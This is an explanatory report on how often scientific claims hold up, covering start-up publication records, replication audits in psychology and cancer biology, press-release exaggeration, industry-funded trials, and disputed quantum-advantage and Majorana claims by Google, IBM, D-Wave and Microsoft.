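MedCity News (2019) reported that the private companies had published 425 papers, 34 of them highly cited, and the other group had published 413, 47 of them highly cited. Ten of the 18 private companies and 12 of the other 29 had no highly cited papers, according to MedTech Dive. Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, accounted for nearly half of the published studies, according to *Healthcare startups should participate in peer review, not stealth research, researchers say* in Becker's Hospital Review.

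Many of these companies did publish, then, but they mostly lacked papers that other scientists cited often. Citations are a rough measure of evidence because they take years to build up, which counts against young companies, and a paper can collect many without anyone repeating the work. More worryingly, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Investors bet billions on health-care start-ups with paltry publication records*, the researchers found no correlation between a company's valuation and its publication record, so investors either had other evidence or did not insist on any.

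*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, reports that more than half of the 317 AI companies it covers had no paper that met its criteria.

Counting products avoids some of the problems with counting companies, because a customer can ask for evidence about the product on sale. *Promises of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* examined 37 AI applications for reading scans of the brain and nervous system. The researchers found no information about scientific validation for 19 of them (51%). Thirteen had at least one peer-reviewed paper, and the other five had only abstracts or publications mentioned on the company's website.

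### What a missing paper means

A claim can be true even if nobody has published a paper about it, so a lack of papers is only weak evidence of fraud. People remember Theranos, which had a thin publication record, because it collapsed, but plenty of other start-ups had equally thin records. Suppose that 1 in 100 highly valued start-ups makes false claims about its main product, that none of these has an important paper, and that half of the honest ones have none either. Learning that a company has no important paper then doubles the odds that its claims are false, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. The 1% is invented, but the odds would only double whatever the true figure, because half of the honest companies also lack an important paper.

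The lack of a paper is better evidence that nobody outside the company has checked the claim, though a count of papers can still mislead. The count in the AI preprint leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies describe their work. Some also release code or models that anyone can test, and a sceptic can learn more from a working model than from a paper.

The preprint also leaves out Google, which is not a start-up but publishes a great deal of AI research. The preprint's count of start-ups is therefore little evidence of how openly the largest companies work, which matters because a few of them have so much influence in the field. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged with those papers more.

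Companies often have ordinary reasons for not publishing. A paper can show competitors how to copy a method, and a company that publishes too early can lose its patent rights. Writing for a journal also takes months that a small team may prefer to spend on its product. These reasons are easier to accept from a company selling office software than from one selling blood tests, because a patient who gets a wrong result may be harmed before the market corrects the mistake.

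Commercial secrecy also affects which results get published. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Industry's share had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. From 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors documented their methods, code and data better than academic papers. One explanation the study offers is that companies release material once it no longer gives them an edge over competitors. If so, the company research that outsiders can check most easily may not be the research behind the products companies now advertise.

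## How often journal findings hold up

A company's track record is hard to judge without knowing how often other research holds up, and journal findings are the natural comparison. Several groups have repeated large numbers of published studies. In most of these projects, about half of the findings or fewer replicated.

### Drug companies that checked academic work

Drug companies carried out two of the best-known audits of published findings. Between 2002 and 2012, cancer researchers at Amgen, a Californian biotechnology company, tried to confirm published findings before building drug programmes on them. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported that Amgen had confirmed the findings of only 6 of the 53 papers it considered landmarks, or 11%. Preclinical research means experiments on cells and animals, before any trial in people.

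Amgen's test was hard to pass. The company deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and such ideas are less likely to be right than small extensions of old ones. Its scientists also tried the findings in additional cells or animals, because a drug programme needs an effect that appears in more than one experimental setup. Begley (2014), who had led the work, told the US president's science advisers in *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data* that in some of the failures Amgen had reproduced the specific data but not the general finding, so those papers' claims were narrowed rather than overturned.

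When Amgen's scientists could not reproduce a result, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up* (2012) recounts a breakfast at which Begley told one lead scientist that Amgen had run an experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that his team had run it six times, got the result once, and published that one because it made the best story.

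Bayer, the German drug maker, had reported similar trouble a year earlier. It asked its laboratory heads about 67 projects, most of them on cancer, that had started from published findings. The published data fully agreed with Bayer's own in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the work or, more often, ended it. Bayer was judging whether a paper was reliable enough to justify more spending, not whether it was false. Begley and Ellis acknowledged that some of Bayer's cancer papers may also have been on Amgen's list, so the two audits may not be entirely independent.

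Neither company would name the papers it had tested. Some authors had made Amgen sign confidentiality agreements before they would help, and Begley told Fox News that "the world will never know" which 47 had failed. As with many company announcements, outsiders could not check Amgen's figure because they had neither the data nor the methods. In 2016 Amgen did publish three attempts to confirm other scientists' findings, with methods and data. *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* (Alberts and Kamb, 2016) announced them, and the company hoped that others would do the same, according to *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies to Confirm Findings* (Keown, 2016).

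There is still good reason to take both companies seriously, because they stood to lose millions if they believed a false result and to miss a good drug if they rejected a true one. But drug companies had also been failing to turn research into medicines, and unreliable academics were a convenient explanation.

### Audits with public data

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, ran the first large audit that outsiders could inspect. It repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, using the original materials where it could and publishing each plan beforehand. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. The strength of the original evidence was a better predictor of a successful repeat than the experience and expertise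 of the team. If the same is true of company research, the strength of the data behind an announcement should be a better guide to whether it will hold up than the company's reputation.

A cancer biology project led from the Center for Open Science set out to do publicly what Amgen had done privately. It also started with 53 papers, in this case all published between 2010 and 2012. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments but finished only 50, from 23 papers. The rest were not completed because of missing details in the papers, unshared data and materials, and technical difficulties, so publication in a journal does not guarantee that outsiders have what they need to repeat an experiment.

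Where the project could compare numerical results, 46% of the findings passed most of its five tests. The figure was 40% for positive findings and 80% for the few findings of no effect. Begley and Ellis reported a far lower rate, 11%, but they counted whole papers that had been chosen for novelty, and they required the results to hold more broadly. The project's open audit supports their conclusion that many preclinical findings fail, but does not confirm their 11% figure.

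The largest recent audit covers the social and behavioural sciences. It is part of SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers and funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted equally.

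All these percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. The table compares the three open audits on two criteria and on how much the effects shrank.

| | Psychology (Open Science Collaboration) | Cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | Social and behavioural sciences (Tyner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample for the percentages | 100 studies | 97 positive effects | Up to 164 papers |
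| Repeat significant in the original direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect within the repeat's margin of error | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| Fall in the typical effect size | About half | 85% (on a different scale) | 58% |

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication, which gave success rates between 29% and 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. A replication rate quoted for a field without its criterion could be almost anywhere in that range.

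The winner's curse would produce roughly this drop in effect size, because the audits mostly repeated positive results. The smaller effects also mean that a failed repeat often leaves the original claim in doubt without refuting it. In the SCORE audit, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and a typical repeat had 545 participants or other units of data. A study of that size would almost never miss a true correlation of 0.25 but would miss one of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the failed repeats therefore probably tested real effects that the original papers exaggerated.

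Findings hold up more often in checks that reuse the original data. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 recent papers from journals that require authors to share data and code. Independent researchers could reproduce the published results from those files 85% of the time. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as adding a control variable or leaving out extreme cases, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Brodeur and colleagues cautioned that their sample was selective, so these rates might be an upper limit. Reanalysis can find coding errors and results that depend on particular analysis choices, but it cannot show whether a result arose by chance in the original sample.

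### Exaggeration by universities

Universities publicise their research too, and their press releases can go further than the papers, as PPL's did. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 health-related releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described. They counted only exaggeration that went beyond the paper, not overstatements in the paper itself. Among the releases to which each comparison applied, 40% gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying animal results to people.

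Journalists mostly followed the releases. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The study was observational, so the releases may not have caused all of that difference. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. A later randomised trial by Adams and colleagues (2019) suggested that cautious wording in releases can carry over into the news without reducing coverage.

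Some company press releases overstate sound papers, but university press offices also do this in about a third of cases. A fair comparison would be between company and university releases. Many readers instead compare a company's release with an academic's paper, which makes companies look worse than they are.

### Industry funding, data and conclusions

Medicine has the best evidence on whether company money changes what studies find. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies had favourable results, for instance, the first ratio would imply about 76% for sponsored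 ones.

These ratios could reflect biased data or biased conclusions. Data are biased when a study's design, or the choice of which results to publish, skews the numbers, for example if a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's. Conclusions are biased when the numbers are fair but researchers claim more than the numbers support. Readers can avoid biased conclusions by skipping them and studying the results, but careful reading does little against biased data if the paper doesn't mention the missing results.

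Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, which points to slanted writing. The results themselves were also more favourable, even though sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of method and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Those checks would not detect a badly chosen rival drug or an unpublished trial. The results may also be more favourable for an innocent reason, since companies pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work. Lundh and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, so the higher ratio does not measure how many company results are false.

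### Why the audit rates don't apply to famous company cases

Comparing the share of well-known company claims that failed with the 49% from the SCORE audit would be worthless, mainly because the cases were selected differently. The SCORE researchers drew papers at random from a list of journals before anyone knew how the repeats would turn out. People remember company claims because they were spectacular or disputed.

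The famous cases cannot give even a rough success rate for company claims, because nobody knows whether they overrepresent failures or successes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of claims hold up, and that people still discuss half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. Failures would then make up 81% of the claims still discussed. But successes could instead be overrepresented, since companies keep reminding people of them.

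The audits also have a narrower scope than most announcements, because they test only whether an effect appears again in new data. A company may claim that its machine did something once, that it was first, or that a product will arrive within four years, and repeating an experiment would not settle any of these claims. The audits covered psychology and cancer biology, which study people and tissues that vary, and there is no reason to expect the same failure rate for mathematical proofs or claims about quantum computers.

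### A fair comparison

A fair study would have to begin before the outcomes were known. Researchers could draw a random sample from all the scientific claims that a fixed set of companies announced in one year. They would pair each claim with a university announcement of the same kind, from the same field and period, that received about as much publicity. They would split each announcement into separate claims and write down at the start what evidence would count for or against each.

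After about five years, other people would grade the claims as held up, narrowed, overturned or unresolved, without knowing which came from companies. Hiding the source would be difficult, because an expert would recognise a famous quantum chip from almost any description. An assistant could remove names and rewrite the evidence in a standard form, and the graders could guess where each claim came from so that the researchers knew how often this had failed to hide the source.

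If 50% of one group's claims held up and 65% of the other's, the study would need about 170 gradable claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Checking the claims would be harder than choosing them. Tyner and colleagues had 1,500 eligible papers but completed repeats for only 164, mostly because of cost, time and a shortage of suitable researchers. Psychology papers made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those completed, so the completed sample was less random than the original list. This problem would be worse for company claims if outsiders could test only the products and data that companies chose to release. Researchers comparing the groups would therefore have to report the untested claims in each group separately. If they left those claims out, a company could improve its score by preventing outsiders from checking its weakest claims.

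## Quantum speed claims tested by faster classical computation

When a company says its quantum computer has beaten ordinary computers, it makes one claim about its own machine and another about how long an ordinary computer would take to do the same task. Testing the first claim usually requires the machine or its data. Anyone with a good enough algorithm can test the second, and physicists have done so repeatedly since 2019. In the best-known case, the estimated time for an ordinary computer has fallen from 10,000 years to seconds.

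Quantum computers store information in qubits. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones, so 53 qubits take about nine quadrillion. A quantum computer has quantum advantage, also called quantum supremacy, if it finishes a defined task faster than any classical (ordinary) computer can. Nobody can test every possible classical algorithm, so a company estimates how long the task would take with the best one it knows. If someone later finds a faster algorithm, it could undermine the company's claim.

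### Random circuit sampling

The usual task is random circuit sampling. The quantum computer applies randomly chosen operations, called gates, to its qubits in rounds called cycles. It then measures every qubit, which gives one string of zeros and ones. Running the same circuit a million times gives a million strings, or samples. The task has no practical use, but it suits a quantum computer and is hard to simulate on a classical one.

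Some strings are more likely than others. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) compares the pattern to the speckles in laser light, which errors destroy. The linear cross-entropy score measures how much of the pattern is left:

**F = 2ⁿ × E[p(z)] − 1**

Here p(z) is the probability that a perfect machine would output the string z, and E is the average over the strings the real machine produced. If the machine outputs strings at random, the average probability is 1/2ⁿ and the score is 0. A perfect machine produces the more probable strings more often. For a long random circuit, this doubles the average probability and gives a score of 1. The score would be roughly 0.002 if 1 string in 500 came from a perfect machine and the rest from coin tosses. The score is also normally a good estimate of the machine's fidelity,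 meaning how closely its quantum state matches the ideal one, but a classical program can raise its score without raising its fidelity.

Researchers have to calculate p(z) by simulating the circuit on a classical computer, because they cannot determine it from the strings alone. When a company claims quantum advantage for a circuit, it is claiming that nobody can do this simulation. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016), which introduced the test, therefore proposed extrapolating from circuits small enough to simulate. Google also runs versions of the large circuit without the gates that link different parts of the chip, so that it can score each part separately and multiply the results. Both methods are reasonable substitutes, but neither calculates the score of the full circuit.

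### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google reported in *Nature* that its Sycamore chip had run a 20-cycle circuit on 53 qubits and produced a million samples in 200 seconds, with a fidelity of about 0.2%. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task.

IBM, which also builds quantum computers, objected the same month. Google had assumed that the full list of nine quadrillion numbers would not fit in Summit's memory. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019) proposed using the machine's hard disks as well as its memory to store the list, and estimated that Summit could then finish "in a matter of days". The list would take up about 72 petabytes at eight bytes per number. The result would also be better than Google's because it would give the exact probability of every string.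 But IBM never ran the calculation, so for two years the dispute was between two estimates.

Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) ran a classical computation in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*. They pointed out that the 10,000-year estimate applied to one particular algorithm and was not a limit on all of them. Their method used a tensor network, in which each gate becomes a small table of numbers, connected to other tables wherever a qubit passes from one gate to the next. To find the probability of an output string, the computer multiplies the tables together and adds up the results over every connection. The order of these steps can greatly change the amount of computation needed, and so can removing a few connections.

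Because Google's Sycamore chip had low fidelity, Pan and colleagues could cut connections and still match it. Each cut made the calculation easier but halved the fidelity of the answer. Eight cuts left 1/256, or 0.39%, and a further approximation lowered this to 0.37%, still nearly twice Sycamore's fidelity. If the chip had achieved 50%, they could have made only one cut without falling below it.

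The calculation produced about a million independent samples in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. Sycamore was still 270 times faster, but 15 hours is far less than the 10,000 years Google had estimated. Pan and colleagues thought a modern supercomputer could ideally do the same calculation in a few dozen seconds.

Some other groups were faster because they did an easier task. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists a Chinese supercomputer that produced a million correlated samples in 304 seconds, whereas Sycamore's samples were independent. Another simulation took 0.6 seconds by splitting the circuit into two separate halves, but scored less than a tenth as high as Sycamore.

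Zhao and colleagues produced three million independent samples in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 GPUs, while Sycamore needed 600 seconds for the same number. Their samples matched Sycamore's score of 0.002, and they called the result the first unambiguous refutation of Google's claim. To reach that score, their program calculated rough probabilities for about three billion candidate strings and kept the three million that looked most likely. Likely strings score higher, so this selection raised the score to about 11 times the simulation's true fidelity of 0.00018.

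Whether this beats Sycamore therefore depends on whether the task was to match its score or its fidelity. Zhao and colleagues matched the score seven times faster, but matching the fidelity would have needed about 11 times as much computation, or around 16 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with Sycamore's ten. They also say they refute Google's claim on energy, but by their own figures the GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, compared with 4.3 for Sycamore's cooling.

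The strongest evidence against the 10,000-year estimate comes from Google. In *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), its researchers estimated that Frontier, Summit's successor, could produce a million samples at Sycamore's actual fidelity in 6 seconds. Frontier is faster than Summit, but most of the improvement came from better algorithms. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) puts the improvement at ten orders of magnitude.

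### The part of Google's claim that survived

Google had published its circuits and the strings that Sycamore produced. Once classical algorithms were good enough, outsiders could calculate the probabilities of those strings and use them to find the score, which Google had only been able to extrapolate. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* reports that one team did this and confirmed Google's prediction. This calculation was harder than producing noisy samples. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) also repeated the experiment in 2021 on its own chip, Zuchongzhi.

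Google's chip worked about as well as the company said, but the estimate of 10,000 years did not hold up. In the dispute over Microsoft's topological qubit, by contrast, critics doubt the measurements themselves. Better classical algorithms led to both findings about Google's chip, and neither would have been possible if Google had released only the score and a description of the circuit.

In 2019 nobody had a classical program that could match Sycamore's speed, and nobody demonstrated a faster one for nearly five years. Google had achieved quantum advantage if the term only means beating the classical methods in use at the time. But its estimate that a classical computer would need 10,000 years implied that the lead would last much longer than it did.

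### Larger circuits, Willow and Quantum Echoes

Google and its competitors have since moved to larger circuits. The estimates below are for producing a million samples on Frontier. They use different assumptions about memory, so they are not a reliable way to rank the machines.

| Machine and year of report | Qubits | Cycles | Fidelity | Estimated classical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Sycamore, 2019 | 53 | 20 | 0.2% | 6 seconds |
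| Google Sycamore, 2023 | 70 | 24 | 0.2% | 50 years |
| Google Sycamore, 2023 | 67 | 32 | 0.1% | 12 years to 10 trillion years |
| USTC Zuchongzhi 3.0, 2024 | 83 | 32 | 0.025% | 6.4 billion years |
| IBM Nighthawk, 2026 | 78 | 40 | 0.018% | 1,200 years to 2.7 million years |

The range for the 67-qubit circuit comes from Google's own table. If each GPU uses only its own memory, the estimate is ten trillion years. Pooling all of Frontier's main memory reduces it to 10,000 years, and using all its disks reduces it to 12 years. The last two figures are probably too low because they ignore the time needed to move data. Still, an announcement that gives only one of these figures leaves out most of the uncertainty.

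The USTC figure comes from *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024), which estimates that its circuit is six orders of magnitude harder to simulate classically than Google's 67-qubit one. The Nighthawk figures come from BlueQubit, a quantum software company that ran the experiment through IBM's ordinary cloud service without special calibration. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues report in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) that the chip took 22 seconds. A result from somebody other than the chip's maker is useful, though BlueQubit also has an interest in quantum computers that work.

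Such estimates depend on finding a good order in which to multiply the tables. Sedrakyan and colleagues found that a search of a few minutes overstated the computation needed by two to five orders of magnitude, so a company could greatly exaggerate its lead by stopping the search early. They searched for up to four hours per circuit and still describe their estimates as upper limits. They also point out that a program using little computation could match their score with a fidelity of only about one in a hundred million, so their estimate is for matching the fidelity, not the score.

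Google has studied that loophole too. If a chip makes too many errors per cycle, distant qubits lose their connection and the circuit behaves like several smaller ones, which a classical program can simulate separately and still score well. Google's researchers found the error rate at which this happens and showed that the error rates of the 67- and 70-qubit circuits were well below it. That rules out this shortcut, but theorists have found others, and Sedrakyan and colleagues acknowledge that under some assumptions about noise a classical computer can do the sampling outright.

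In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a 105-qubit chip, and said it had completed a sampling task in under five minutes that would take the Frontier supercomputer ten septillion (10^25) years. That estimate came from Google's blog. It gained prestige from the peer-reviewed *Nature* paper published with the announcement, but the paper was about error correction and did not include the estimate.

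Google made its next, more modest claim in October 2025, when it reported in *Nature* that Willow had run an algorithm called Quantum Echoes 13,000 times faster than the best classical algorithm could on one of the fastest supercomputers. The output is a measurable physical quantity, so another quantum computer of similar quality could check it by repeating the calculation, which is impossible with random strings. But classical methods improved by a factor of ten billion against the 2019 circuit, and a much smaller improvement would erase a 13,000-fold lead. The speed claim should not count as having held up until independent groups have seriously tried to simulate Quantum Echoes and failed.

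### IBM, 2023

In June 2023, IBM reported in *Nature* that its 127-qubit Eagle chip had accurately simulated a simple model of magnetism at a scale beyond brute-force classical calculation. IBM called this evidence for the "utility" of quantum computers but did not claim quantum advantage. Within weeks, other physicists had simulated the experiment on classical computers, with one group using a laptop.

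IBM's measurements held up, but the suggestion that classical computers could not match them proved wrong, partly because IBM had chosen a physical problem. The qubits in a model of a magnet interact in an orderly way that a classical program can exploit, whereas random circuits have as little structure as possible. This is awkward for companies that want to show a useful quantum computation, because the useful problems are often the ones that classical methods handle best.

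### D-Wave's million years

D-Wave, a listed company that sells quantum computers, made a much bolder claim about magnetism. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (2024), King, Nocera and colleagues wrote that "no known approach" could match the accuracy of D-Wave's machine in a reasonable time, and that the machine could answer questions "of practical importance" that classical computers could not. *Science* published the work in March 2025.

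D-Wave's machine is an annealer. It starts with all the qubits in one simple state and gradually strengthens the couplings between them, rather than running a sequence of gates. Each coupling pushes two qubits either to agree or to disagree. D-Wave set the couplings at random, so no arrangement of the qubits could satisfy all of them. Physicists call such a system a spin glass. The machine measured every qubit after 7 to 40 billionths of a second, and the researchers repeated this process to calculate how strongly the qubits were correlated.

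On small systems, the researchers compared the results with near-exact classical calculations and found close agreement. The largest systems were too big for such calculations, so they checked that the correlations grew with time and system size at the rate theory predicts for such a system as it passes through a phase transition.

According to D-Wave, matching its largest results would take Frontier nearly a million years. A review, *Quantum Advantage* (2026), puts the estimate at millions of years, with 700 petabytes of storage and about as much electricity as the world now uses annually. The estimate is based on a method called matrix product states, a tensor network that arranges the qubits in a line. This works well for a chain, but in a three-dimensional lattice many neighbouring qubits end up far apart on the line, and the tables needed to connect them become enormous. D-Wave's team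 had tried other methods, including neural networks and a two-dimensional tensor network, and found them inadequate.

### The rebuttals

Two groups posted rebuttals the same month. In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 qubits with errors below 7%. They said this matched or beat existing quantum hardware.

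The other group, from the Flatiron Institute in New York and Boston University, included four physicists who had already simulated IBM's experiment. The group's paper, *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025), used a network with the same shape as the lattice. It applied belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s in which each table repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of the network behind it until the summaries stop changing. The answer is exact if the network contains no loops. Because lattices contain loops, the group used more accurate methods for the final measurements, such as adding corrections for short loops.

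Tindall and colleagues measured their error as D-Wave did, by comparing correlations between pairs of qubits with near-exact values. Their error was lower than the quantum computer's on two-dimensional lattices rolled into cylinders and on diamond lattices, and about the same on a cubic lattice of up to 54 qubits. The amount of computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. In systems of hundreds of qubits, they reproduced the predicted behaviour at the phase transition.

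D-Wave's researchers replied in April. King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in a *Comment on* the Flatiron paper, praised the new methods but listed what they had left out:

- the biclique, in which the qubits form two groups and those in one group connect to those in the other;
- couplings of exactly +1 or −1, which make correlations spread faster than the finely graded couplings that the Flatiron group used;
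- the largest three-dimensional lattices and the longest annealing times;
- correlations among four qubits, and complete samples of the final state.

They added that they had never claimed two-dimensional lattices were beyond classical computers. They estimated that calculating all the four-qubit correlations on D-Wave's largest lattice, for 300 different sets of random couplings, would take the Flatiron method hundreds of thousands of years on a single processor. But that estimate assumes the program would calculate each correlation separately, and they conceded in the comment that faster ways may exist.

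*Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (Nocera, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) then tested belief propagation on harder cases. The method did worse at longer annealing times, especially with couplings of +1 and −1. The result is plausible, because longer annealing spreads correlations around larger loops. But the reference answers came from D-Wave's own machine, on problems too large for an equally good classical check, so the test is weaker evidence than a comparison with exact values.

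*Science* published the Flatiron paper in May 2026, with new results for large diamond lattices. The institute's parent organisation announced it under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*, and D-Wave responded with a press release titled "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands". D-Wave repeated most of its objections from the year before and said its hardest cases "remain beyond the reach of current classical methods".

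In June, Sels (2026), one of the Flatiron paper's authors, used an approximate method in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* to reproduce how the biclique systems behave at the phase transition, including a statistic based on four-qubit correlations. The result also weakens D-Wave's evidence for its largest systems, because if a rough approximation can give the predicted behaviour, seeing that behaviour does not show that the quantum computer got the individual correlations right.

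*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, September 2026) covered all four main types of lattice. Wiersema, now at Flatiron, co-authored D-Wave's *Science* paper. His simulations came close to the quantum computer's accuracy wherever near-exact answers existed, though they had trouble with the larger cubic lattices. On a 72-qubit biclique, his results differed from D-Wave's by about 7.6%, which he considered reasonable given the machine's noise.

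| | Lattices | Largest size | Annealing time (billionths of a second) | Couplings | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave's *Science* paper | Square, diamond, cubic, biclique | 567 qubits | 7–40 | Graded, and ±1 | Full samples, pair and four-qubit correlations |
| Mauron and Carleo | Diamond | 128 qubits | 7 | Graded | Pair correlations, energy |
| Tindall and colleagues | Cylinder, diamond, cubic | Hundreds of qubits, but 54 on cubic | 7–20 where checked against exact values | Graded | Pair correlations |
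| Wiersema | Cylinder, diamond, cubic, biclique | 128 qubits on diamond, 72 on biclique | 7 and 20 | Graded | Pair correlations |

D-Wave is right that nobody has reproduced its largest and hardest cases. Its machine is also still much faster on some of the cases that others have reproduced. Wiersema's simulations took hundreds of GPU-hours, while the quantum computer takes seconds. He expects his current method to need too much computation for the largest lattices, and he has not tried couplings of ±1. He thinks the results "sharpen, rather than settle" the question.

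The two sides also disagree about what would refute the claim. D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, says critics must reproduce everything, including the hardest cases and the full set of measurements. That makes sense if the claim is that at least one of D-Wave's calculations is beyond classical computers, because critics then have to match all of them. But D-Wave can keep adding calculations. After the first rebuttals, its researchers extended one cubic lattice from 432 qubits to 3,367, so critics who matched everything in the *Science* paper would still have a larger case to match.

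However, the 2024 preprint went further and said that no known approach could match the annealer's accuracy. Tindall and colleagues have since exceeded that accuracy on diamond lattices, which narrows the claim. D-Wave's own researchers wrote in their comment that the classical advances "narrow the parameter space" in which the company had demonstrated an advantage, but neither press release mentioned this.

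### Eleven claims

*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) lists 11 claims of quantum advantage made up to December 2024. It grades two as refuted, four as weakly refuted, two as challenged and three as unrefuted. The list predates the rebuttals of D-Wave's claim.

Six of the claims came from companies and five from USTC, a sample far too small to show whether companies exaggerate more than universities. Classical computers have clearly caught up with two company claims, Google's from 2019 and IBM's from 2023. If chance alone decided which two of the 11 claims failed, both would be company claims 27% of the time.

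Even the overall rate is uncertain. Six of 11 claims (55%) were at least weakly refuted, but with a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The claims also aren't a random sample. Several used the same kind of task, so one new algorithm could undermine more than one of them. Critics have had less time to work on the recent claims, and famous claims attract more attention. Miles Stoudenmire, one of the Flatiron physicists, said his group chose D-Wave's problem over a more arbitrary one because it had "a big claim attached to it".

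## Microsoft's Majorana claims tested by reanalysis of the data

Microsoft's main quantum claim is harder to check than those of Google and D-Wave, which critics could test on their own computers. It concerns a state of matter inside devices that few other laboratories can make. Physicists who doubt the company have mostly reanalysed the data behind its papers, when they could get it. Their complaints have led to two retractions and several corrections, and these physicists now dispute Microsoft's claims about its latest chips.

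### Majorana zero modes and their imitators

A small disturbance can wipe out the information in a qubit. Microsoft wants to avoid this by spreading the information across two places far apart, so that a disturbance in one cannot change it.

Microsoft's devices use a thin semiconductor wire in contact with a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when very cold. Theory predicts that, in the right magnetic field and at the right voltage, electrons in the wire will form a state split equally between the wire's two ends. Each half is a Majorana zero mode, named after the physicist Ettore Majorana. It is a quasiparticle, meaning that many electrons together behave like one particle. It is called a zero mode because adding an electron to the state takes no energy.

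The state can be empty or full, which makes the number of electrons in the wire even or odd. This property, called parity, stores the information. Neither end carries the parity alone, so noise at one end cannot reveal or change it. The state's two halves overlap slightly in the middle of the wire, which causes some error, but the overlap shrinks exponentially with the wire's length. If one wire reduces the error by a factor of 100, a wire twice as long reduces it by a factor of 10,000. The protection is incomplete because a stray electron that enters the wire still flips the parity.

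More ordinary states can produce the same signal. A defect or an uneven voltage can trap an electron near one end of the wire, in what physicists call an Andreev bound state. If the state's energy is close to zero, it lets current through at zero voltage, just as a Majorana mode would. But the trapped state sits in one place, so a qubit built on it would have no special protection. Real wires contain many defects, and experimenters adjust voltages and magnetic fields until a signal appears, so there are many chances to mistake an ordinary state for a Majorana mode.

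### Two retractions and a disputed correction

In 2018 a Microsoft-backed group at Delft University of Technology reported in *Nature* what looked like a way to distinguish a Majorana mode from an ordinary state. In theory, a Majorana mode should raise the wire's conductance at zero voltage to exactly 2e²/h (a resistance of about 12,900 ohms), where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. The conductance should then stay at that value while experimenters vary other settings, whereas an ordinary state might only pass through it. The Delft group reported such a plateau.

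Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, two physicists who once worked in the same Delft group, obtained fuller data and found that the raw files conflicted with the published results. *Major(ana) Backpedaling* (Choi, 2021) reports that they made no progress with the authors and complained to *Nature*, and that the authors retracted the paper in 2021. In the retraction, the authors admitted that they had "unnecessarily corrected" some of the data and mislabelled a graph. They had smoothed out sudden jumps in the measurements without telling readers and left out part of the range they had measured. Over the full range, the conductance did not stay within the stated margin of the predicted value.

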